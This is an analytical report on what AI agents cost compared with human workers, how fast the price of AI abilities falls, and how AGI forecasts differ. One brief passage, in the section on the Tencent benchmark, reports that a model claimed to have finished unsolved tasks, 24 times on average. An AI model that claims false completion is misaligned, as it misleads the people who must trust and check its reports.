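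The AI costs are estimates too. METR's data give only the total number of tokens in a run, so the reply assumes that half are input and half are output. It uses prices from the marketplace OpenRouter, which can be higher than the developer's own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, cost twice as much there as directly from Anthropic. The equal split probably overstates costs as well, because agents usually read far more than they write and input tokens are cheaper.

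An error in the human costs has the opposite effect. METR warns that its task times are probably too long, because the people it pays know less about each project than someone who works on it every day. If a regular employee would be three times as fast, an agent that seemed to cost 3% as much as a person would cost 9% as much, which is still cheap.

The cost of checking could matter much more. Suppose someone checks every result, catches every failure, and then does the failed tasks from scratch. Let *a* be the cost of the agent's attempt and *v* the cost of checking it, both as fractions of what a person would charge for the task, and let *p* be the chance of success. The expected cost is *a* + *v* + (1 − *p*), so using the agent saves money only if

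*a* + *v* < *p*

If an agent's attempt costs 3% of what it costs to have a person do the task, and succeeds 50% of the time, the agent is worth using as long as checking its work costs less than 47% of the person's cost. Even if the AI were free, this limit would rise only to 50%.

Benchmarks can also overstate how much of an agent's work is usable. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that project maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. If the same were true here, the success rate would fall from 50% to 25%, and checking would have to cost no more than 22% of doing the task for the agent to save money. Trying again would not always help, because an agent fails some tasks every time.

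METR says some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly or hard to detect. It also warns that halving how often an agent needs help may not halve the human work, because the remaining failures are likely to be more complicated. So an agent can be very cheap to run and still save little money.

### Agents released in 2026

METR (2026) proposed comparing people and agents by their "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent achieves more, and above it the person does. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated, partly from interviews with two contributors, that making training 1% faster takes about 16 hours of human work, which costs roughly $2,500.

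Six models then worked on the problem alone, with up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, with an expenditure horizon of $2,300, and Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster, with a horizon of $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought only about half to 60% of these gains came from changes worth adopting.

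The agents' returns ran out much as Ord described, but the AI itself was a small part of the cost. Around 70% to 90% went on renting chips for experiments, and METR thinks its setup used them inefficiently. The result also depends heavily on what a person would need to spend to make the same progress. If a person could get a 1% improvement for $1,000, Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon would be only $120, and at $10,000 it would be $14,400. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test left out newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

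*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), an October 2026 benchmark led by researchers at the Chinese company Tencent, does include GPT-5.6 Sol and the still newer GPT-6 Astra. It tested 15 models on 77 tasks, such as repairing a scientific analysis or reproducing how an unseen program behaves, and allowed three hours for each task. The last column below is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, that figure is calculated from the other two columns.

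| Model | Tasks solved | Average cost per task | Total cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37 | $397 | $838 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 | $68 | about $163 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | $32 | about $145 |
| Hunyuan hy4 (Tencent's own model) | 15 | $4 | $19 |

Running the whole benchmark cost about $5,200 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $30,600 with GPT-6 Astra, which solved five more tasks. Each additional success therefore cost about $5,000, enough to pay an engineer at $120 an hour for a full working week. Li and colleagues don't estimate how long the tasks would take a person, so these results can't be used to calculate the ratio of AI to human costs.

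On the research tasks in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), the cost difference was smaller in dollars but still large. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 0.790, at an average of $89.90 per task, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 for $16.50.

Most of the money in the Tencent benchmark went on failures. GPT-6 Astra spent an average of $101 on tasks it solved and $664 on tasks it didn't. Across all the models, stopping every run after an hour would have kept 58% of the successes for only 18% of the spending, which fits the reply's finding about spending caps. Li and colleagues used list prices without the discount that developers often give when a model rereads the same text, so real bills would be lower, especially in the later hours.

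But the benchmark checked the agents' work automatically. On the tasks it never solved, GPT-6 Astra claimed to have finished 24 times on average. If an engineer on $120 an hour spent 15 minutes checking each claim, the checking would cost $720, more than the $664 spent on the AI. In practice, most customers would give up before checking that many claims.

### Why can AI bills exceed salaries?

Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios in April 2026 that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) includes this and similar reports. A software engineer in Stockholm thought he probably spent more than his salary on Claude, and some heavy users had bills above $150,000 a month. Uber's engineers had already used up the company's AI budget for the year. By June, Uber had capped each employee's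 AI spending at $1,500 a month (Landymore, 2026, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*).

Most companies spend far less on AI per employee than the heaviest spenders do. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, tracks AI spending among its business customers. *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* (Dina, 2026) reports what the top 1% were spending in June 2026. That is just under half the roughly $16,000 a month that a software engineer in the United States earns. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that by October the top 1% were spending $10,200 per employee a month, while the median company spent $16.32.

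A company's AI bill is roughly what it would have paid people for the same work, multiplied by the cost ratio. So if the company gives AI more work, the bill can rise while the ratio stays low. An engineer can run several agents at once, and cheaper AI makes it worthwhile to give them tasks that nobody would have paid a person to do. In October, the average price of a token fell 21% among Ramp's customers, but Kharazian found that their total spending still rose slightly.

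This can't be the whole explanation for the largest bills, though. At a cost ratio of 3%, an AI bill of $16,000 a month would buy work that 33 engineers would do for about $530,000. Few companies would say that one engineer with AI agents produces that much. Either much of the AI's work has little value, or the cost ratio in ordinary use is well above 3%.

Some of the spending was wasteful. Amazon ranked employees on a leaderboard by how many tokens they used, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews. Landymore reports that a senior Uber executive saw no clear productivity gains to justify the expense. Catanzaro's team works on deep learning, so the "compute" he mentioned may also include the cost of training experiments.

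Companies' AI bills don't usually replace salaries either. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share of weekly token use among Ramp's customers fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as for ordinary card purchases. If agents were working around the clock, that share would be about 14%. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. These companies are paying for both the AI and the time people spend directing it. Neither Ord's hourly costs nor the 3% ratio includes that time.

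## How quickly does a given AI ability become cheaper?

The two most direct studies find that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark falls about 5-fold to 13-fold a year. At that pace, if an AI costs 100 times as much as a person at first, it would cost the same as the person two or three years later. The main doubt is whether cheaper models that match an older model's benchmark score can also do the same work as well.

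### Following one score over time

To measure how fast an AI ability gets cheaper, researchers pick a benchmark score and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. Comparing the prices of this year's and last year's best models is a poor measure because the new model is usually better as well. If the cheapest way to score 75% on a test costs $10 one January and $2 the next, using a different model, the price of that ability has fallen fivefold. This is true even if neither model's own price changed and the newest model costs $50 to run on the same test.

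Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought* for Epoch AI, measured the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. He found that it has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, which compounds to a roughly 13-fold fall each year.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an extreme example. In January 2025, a new OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. This is about 80-fold a year, far above the average.

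A single price cut may explain part of the fall. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on 30 July that OpenAI had just reduced Luna's price by 80%. If Roodman and Bye used the reduced price, the cut accounts for a factor of five, and the remaining fall is about 28-fold a year.

Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics. They fell fastest, 75-fold a year, just after a model first reached a given score; two years later, the rate had slowed to 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up.

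### Why do the estimates differ?

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a somewhat slower fall, of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest token prices they could find in archived web pages, from April 2024 to November 2025. They then dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, and fitted this equation to the rest:

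log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Price is the cost of running the whole benchmark, and t is the date in years. The logit of a score s is log(s/(1 − s)), which reflects that going from 90% to 95% is harder than from 50% to 55%. β₂ is the yearly change in log price for models with the same score, so a more negative β₂ means prices fall faster.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% confidence interval |
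|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

A value below 1 means that costs rose, so the software estimate, based on only 13 data points, is compatible with no fall in costs. This is a serious gap in the evidence because software engineering is the closest of the three to paid work.

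To isolate the contribution of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep the price of running them close to the cost of the computation. The cost of reaching a given score with them fell about 4.6-fold a year. Hardware prices fell 30% a year, which explains a factor of about 1.4 and leaves roughly 3-fold a year for algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts this figure and attributes most of it to distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one.

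An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that prices fell much faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark and score. It used the price per token, which can fall much faster than the price of an answer because reasoning models often produce many more tokens than older models. Gundlach and colleagues also had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark and left out 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

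The rate of decline also depends on which score is chosen. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Given this much variation, 5-fold and 13-fold are not far apart.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a far slower fall. Zhu combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one measure of capability and estimated how the list price per token changed for models of equal capability. The price fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%), but did not fall in the last seven months of that period. Six of the benchmarks that Zhu used to compare older and newer models showed signs that developers had trained on the test questions. Without those six, the price fell about 30% a year, and the interval included zero under two of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement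 error.

Part of the difference is that Zhu averaged over all the models on sale, while Roodman looked for the cheapest. But even the price of the cheapest token from a model above a fixed level of capability fell only 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level.

The number of tokens per answer probably explains much of the rest. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same result, at roughly a third of the total cost. The number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6 but the cost by only about 3, so the price per token must have nearly tripled. An index of token prices would have risen over those months, even though the same result became much cheaper.

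Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but could not tell from the data whether it had risen or fallen. The data covered only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest costs, so Zhu could not use them to test the 13-fold figure. A company that wants to automate a particular job can switch to whichever model does it most cheaply, so Roodman's measure is more suitable for estimating an affordability date. Zhu's better reflects the prices faced by customers who choose typical models and pay by the token.

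### Are high running costs permanent?

Ord has argued that reinforcement learning, which developers now use to improve their models, will impose a lasting cost on users. The method trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. He thinks it helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which users have to pay for on every task.

His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much computation per answer raised o1's score on a mathematics exam from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times as much computation.

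Epoch AI replied in February 2026, agreeing that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely through longer outputs, and that hard tasks often need more steps however good the model is. But it thought the 10,000-fold figure rested on too little data, since Ord had read the slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one study, at a much smaller scale than o1, one method's slope was more than twice another's.

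Epoch AI's stronger objection was that high running costs fall over time. Once a large model can do a task, developers can distil the ability into a smaller one. They can also train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each generation of chips also does the same computation for less money. Epoch AI estimated very roughly that these changes reduce the cost of a given ability 5-fold to 10-fold a year. If an AI could first copy a complex web interface perfectly for $50,000, a 10-fold annual reduction would bring the cost down to $500 two years later.

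Both arguments fit the data in *The Price of Progress*. The cost of reaching a given score fell, but the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues also found that scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast when they held the cost of running the benchmark constant. So customers who always want the best model face the rising costs that Ord described, while customers with a fixed task can wait for the price to fall.

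Replacing a skilled worker is a fixed job in this sense, so Ord's argument is mostly about how expensive the first AI that can do it will be, while Epoch AI's is about how long it will stay expensive. Today's agents complete METR's tasks, when they succeed, for about 3% of what a person would cost, which gives little sign of a high starting cost. But those tasks are much narrower than the work that definitions of AGI cover.

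### From a rate of fall to a delay

Let c be an AI's cost ratio when it first becomes able to do the work, m the highest ratio a buyer will accept, and r the factor by which the cost falls each year. After T years the ratio is c/rᵀ. Setting this equal to m gives the delay between the arrival date and the affordability date:

T = log(c/m) / log(r)

If a system first costs 100 times as much as the people who do the same work, and its price falls 13-fold a year, it matches their cost in about 1.8 years (log(100)/log(13)). Meeting LEAP's limit of five times human cost requires a 20-fold fall, which takes about 1.2 years.

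| Yearly fall in cost | Basis for the rate | Years to human cost | Years to five times human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Roodman's average | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 10-fold | Top of Gundlach and colleagues' range | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 5-fold | Bottom of their range | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 3-fold | Better algorithms alone | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.7-fold | Their lowest band of scores, and close to Zhu's token prices | 8.7 | 5.6 |

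The delay depends more on how fast the cost falls than on where it starts. If the system first cost 1,000 times as much as a person instead of 100 times, the delay would grow by only 0.9 years if the cost fell 13-fold a year, or 1.4 years if it fell 5-fold. Slowing the fall from 13-fold to 1.7-fold a year would make the delay almost five times as long. If the system is cheaper than a person from the start, there is no delay.

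The formula also shows how much a definition's cost limit can move a forecast. Two forecasters could agree about the technology while one uses LEAP's limit and the other requires AI to cost no more than a human. Their dates should then be about seven months apart if costs fall 13-fold a year, and exactly a year apart if they fall 5-fold a year.

### Would the price fall as fast for real work?

The calculation assumes that a cheap model that matches an earlier model's score can also do the same work. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models tend to be more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. High scores are an imperfect guide even for the best models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

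A reader of Roodman and Bye's post expected the cost of finished work to fall much more slowly than the cost of a benchmark score, because finished work also requires retries and a person to approve the result. For example, suppose each attempt at first costs 100 times what a person would charge, half of the attempts succeed, and checking each one costs 30% of the person's price. By the condition from the previous section, the agent saves money only when an attempt costs less than 20% of the person's price. That requires a 500-fold fall, which takes 2.4 years if the cost falls 13-fold a year, or 3.9 years if it falls 5-fold a year. If checking costs more than half of the person's price, the agent can't save money however far the cost of an attempt falls.

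The price a customer pays may also differ greatly from what the AI costs to run. Zhu points out that companies may subsidise their prices or set them strategically, and that list prices leave out private discounts. A subsidy that stays the same size has little effect on the calculation. If removing it doubled every price, the delay would grow by about three months if prices were falling 13-fold a year, or five months if they were falling 5-fold. Subsidies that grew throughout the period would distort the calculation more, because part of the measured fall in price would come from investors' losses and would stop when those losses stopped.

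Scarce chips could keep prices up for longer. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes podcast host Dwarkesh Patel's argument that computation could become ten or more times as expensive. Patel thinks AI is cheap relative to people partly because it still can't do much of what the best people do. Once it can, he expects buyers with valuable work to outbid everyone else for chips until robots greatly expand chip production. A tenfold rise would add 0.9 years to the delay if prices otherwise fall 13-fold a year, and 1.4 years if they fall 5-fold. It would also come when it matters most to the forecast, because the arrival of AI that can replace skilled people would cause it.

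The rate at which costs fall won't be constant either. Suppose it slows steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year over two years, as in Roodman's data, and then stays at 4.7-fold. A system that starts at 100 times the cost of a human would match that cost in about 1.4 years, sooner than the 1.8 years at a constant 13-fold, because the fastest falls come first. But a system that starts at 10,000 times the cost of a human would take about 4.2 years instead of 3.6.

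The fall in cost could slow much more if distillation stops working. Epoch AI thinks there is probably a size below which a model can't be a good general agent, however well it is trained. If hardware getting 30% cheaper each year were the only saving left, a 100-fold fall in cost would take about 13 years.

AI may also find new savings. OpenAI attributes its recent efficiency gains to improvements in its models, the systems that run them and the software that connects them to their tools. According to Willison, the company used its larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to find calculations that its systems could skip, do in advance or run in parallel, and said this work made the July price cuts possible.

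## What dates do forecasters give, and for which milestones?

As of December 2026, forecasts range from 2027 to the next century. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning that some company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. LEAP's median expert expects AGI in 2050. Both could be right, because an AI could take over one company's research without being on sale, affordable or good at other jobs. But the difference between these milestones is unlikely to explain the full 23-year gap, and forecasts for almost the same event can still be 15 years apart.

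### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described how AI might automate its own development over the course of 2027. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later because they also gave some probability to dates much further off. Many readers took the title as a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario came out. The other authors' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

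Since then the group has mostly forecast the Automated Coder milestone, when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The table tracks forecasts by Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Rapid self-improvement by AI | 2028 | later 2020s or early 2030s |
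| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress had been slower than in the AI 2027 scenario, at about 65% of its pace by one measure and 75% by July 2026. But progress was faster than the group had come to expect. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought their dates forward in April, partly because METR's time horizons were doubling more quickly.

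Judgment also played a part in that change. Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At his estimate of a doubling every four months, the lower requirement brings his date forward by about six months, a third of the total change.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a forecasting method that doesn't depend on the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, which nobody knows. It uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of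 May 2028. His overall median, which combines several methods in a fuller model, was six months earlier.

The two authors differed much more about the end of their 80% intervals than about the start. Kokotajlo's interval ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

In November the group revised its forecasts again, after METR estimated that AI was already speeding up AI development considerably. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's date for this harder milestone is about two years earlier than his August median for the easier one. The methods behind the new forecast mostly gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028.

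They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. TED-AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work. According to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Kokotajlo's forecast earlier in 2026 implied a 28% chance of TED-AI by the end of the current presidential term in January 2029. The lowest November figure, 35%, is higher and is for a date a year earlier. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the news was urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions.

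### Panels, surveys and prediction sites

The Forecasting Research Institute ran LEAP's eighth wave between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Multiplying the 80% by the experts' chances for each date gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the probability is spread evenly between the last two dates, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, so the usual headline of 2050 makes the experts sound more confident of that date than they are.

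AI researchers gave similar dates in the autumn 2023 AI Impacts survey, which was still the latest large survey in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Their median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, down from 2060 in the survey a year before. Their median for the "full automation of labor" was 2116, down from 2164.

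The review attributes the second date to full automation also requiring economic deployment, but the survey asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used them. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap between the two answers therefore comes more from the wording than from any real difference between the milestones.

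Other groups expect human-level AI much sooner. In the AI Futures Project's survey on AI progress in 2025, the median forecast for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that 90% of respondents expected this milestone by 2040, and describes them as, roughly, junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. The survey's definition, unlike the AI Impacts one, leaves out physical work and price, and the two surveys also reached very different people.

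Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has questions about two milestones. The easier one is "weakly general" AI, a single system that can do various things a typical college graduate finds easy. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026*, these include answering SAT mathematics questions from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. At the time of that article, the forecast was January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year earlier. By around June 2026, after the forecast date had passed, the forecast was June 2028, and a few months later it was September 2027. For the harder milestone, which Metaculus calls simply "general AI", the forecast was November 2030.

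Two individual forecasts fall between these and LEAP's. Toby Ord, writing for Forethought, gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He also cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

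### What the laboratories expect

The heads of AI companies have given some of the earliest dates. By April 2025, as Kokotajlo and colleagues noted, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. In a March 2025 submission to the US government, quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI", which would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. A month earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called this level of ability possible by 2026 or 2027 and almost certain by 2030.

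That period has now begun. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) recounts that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The proof bears only on the mathematical part of Anthropic's forecast, which also covers subjects such as biology and engineering.

Recent statements from the laboratories are more urgent but less precise. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" but gives no year. Bauschard also mentions a November essay by Meta's chief AI officer warning that superintelligence is arriving.

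A forecast needs a defined milestone as well as a date. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that Benaich did not define AGI, which will make the prediction hard to grade in a year.

The table below lists the main forecasts by central date. Percentages after a range show how much of the probability it contains.

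| Forecaster | Made | Milestone | Cost limit | Central date | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Nobel-level ability in most disciplines | none stated | late 2026 or early 2027 | not given |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | none | 2027 | February 2027 to mid-2028, across most methods |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI | none | not given | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
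| Metaculus | mid-2026 | Weakly general AI | none stated | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 (50%) |
| Metaculus | mid-2026 | General AI | none stated | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 (50%) |
| Ord | early 2026 | Transformative AI | none | 2038 | 3 to 100 years away (80%) |
| Erdil | by early 2026 | Full automation of remote work | none stated | 2045 | not given |
| AI researchers | autumn 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | cheaper than people | 2047 | years to centuries (80%) |
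| LEAP superforecasters | April to May 2026 | AGI | 5 times human cost | 2047, if before 2100 | not given |
| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | AGI | 5 times human cost | 2050, if before 2100 | 2039 to 2065 (50%) |
| AI researchers | autumn 2023 | Full automation of labour | cheaper than people | 2116 | not given |

### Could 2027 and 2050 both be right?

A company could have a Superhuman AI Researcher in secret and at any cost. LEAP's AGI must be on sale for no more than five times the cost of human labour, outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and be recognised as AGI by most of the panel.

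The price condition alone can separate the two. Suppose an AI costs $500 an hour to run, whatever the job. A laboratory whose researchers cost $1,000 an hour would pay half as much for the AI, but a firm that pays a bookkeeper $50 an hour would pay ten times as much, which is twice LEAP's limit.

Agreement could also take time, because people already use the term "AGI" differently. Ord mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* arguing that frontier AI should already count as AGI, though his own standard is somewhat higher.

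To see how far apart the dates could be, suppose a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives at the end of 2027. The table adds up the delays for the later steps in a fast case and a slow case. The price delays come from the previous section. They assume that costs start at 100 times human cost and fall 13-fold a year in the fast case and 1.7-fold a year in the slow case. The other delays are made up.

| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
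|---|---|---|
| AI reaches LEAP's standard in every occupation | 1 year | 6 years |
| Running cost falls to five times human cost | 1.2 years | 5.6 years |
| The developer puts the system on sale | no delay | 1 year |
| Most of the panel agrees that it is AGI | 6 months | 3 years |
| **Date of LEAP's AGI** | **2030** | **2043** |

The different milestones account for about three years of the gap in the fast case and 16 in the slow one. For AGI to arrive as late as 2050, the delays would have to be even longer, even though at least one company would already have superhuman researchers who could work on making AI broader and cheaper. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 therefore probably doubts that such researchers will exist soon, or that they would speed up the remaining progress very much.

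Comparing TED-AI with LEAP's AGI takes fewer assumptions, because TED-AI sets a higher standard for most work. A system as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks should easily beat the 90th percentile. So if TED-AI arrives before 2028, the main things that could delay LEAP's AGI beyond 2039 are price, release and recognition. Price is unlikely to cause that delay. If costs fell fivefold a year, the system would have to start at over a billion times human cost to stay above LEAP's cost limit for 12 years. Even if costs fell only 1.7-fold a year, it would have to start at about 2,900 times human cost.

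LEAP's experts give AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039. For this to be consistent with a 35% chance of TED-AI before 2028, TED-AI would have to fail LEAP's test for 12 years in at least 43% of the cases where it arrives that early. With a 65% chance of TED-AI, the minimum would be 69%. A long period of secrecy or a severe chip shortage might cause such a delay in some cases, but hardly in that many, so most of this disagreement must be about what AI will be able to do.

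Erdil's forecast supports the same conclusion. Automating all remote work is close to automating all white-collar work, and neither forecast has a stated price limit. Yet Erdil's median is 2045, while Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was already 2030 earlier in 2026.

Milestones explain more of the difference between LEAP and Ord. The institute also asked its panel how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance to an impact comparable to agriculture's and 11% to one comparable to the rise of humans. That adds up to a 35% chance of something like transformative AI by 2040, well above the 20% they give AGI by 2039. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians, but they suggest that many panellists expect AI to transform the world before it meets LEAP's demanding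 definition of AGI. The 35% is also much closer to Ord's forecast of a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2038.

### Slowdowns and older forecasts

The AI Futures Project's dates assume that companies don't deliberately slow down. In August the group said its forecasts were conditional on development going as fast as technically feasible, and in November it said they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. AI Impacts similarly told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. LEAP, Metaculus, Ord and Erdil attach no such condition, so their dates should allow for the chance of a slowdown.

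*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October that leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Trump opposed one because he feared that China would gain an advantage. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027 if there is no slowdown, and a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past that year. The overall chance of arrival in 2027 is then 42%, so the forecaster can expect it that year under the AI Futures Project's condition but still think a later date more likely overall.

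The same adjustment narrows the gap with LEAP. If there is a 50% chance of a slowdown that delays TED-AI past 2039, the 35% to 65% range falls to 17.5% to 32.5%. The bottom of that range is compatible with the LEAP experts' 20%, but only if AI that has not arrived by 2028 is very unlikely to arrive in the following decade, which few people who hold either view would expect.

Most of the forecasts in the table are also older than METR's autumn estimate of how much AI is speeding up its own development. LEAP's answers may already have been slightly dated when the survey closed. On 8 May, METR reported an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, close to the 3.4 hours that the median expert expected by the end of the year. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that most forecasts of the past 18 months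 underestimated AI progress.

LEAP's next AGI forecast may therefore be earlier, though its experts have changed their minds slowly so far. Over the nine months to spring 2026, the experts who answered both times raised their average estimate of AI's impact by only 0.2 of a level on Silver's ten-level scale. New evidence can't explain most of the gap between Kokotajlo and LEAP's experts, who were already about 20 years apart before METR's autumn estimate.

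## How much can AI shorten the timeline by speeding up AI research?

AI has probably already sped up progress at one leading company, Anthropic, by a factor of about 1.7. If that progress produces AI that speeds up research even more, superintelligence could follow within a year or two.

### The loop and the force against it

AI can write the code for an experiment, run it and suggest what to try next. Better AI therefore helps labs find algorithms that produce still better AI. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model includes this feedback loop.

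However, researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further one takes more effort. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that laboratories used to make up for this by hiring more people and buying more computation. Progress speeds up only if AI adds to research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder.

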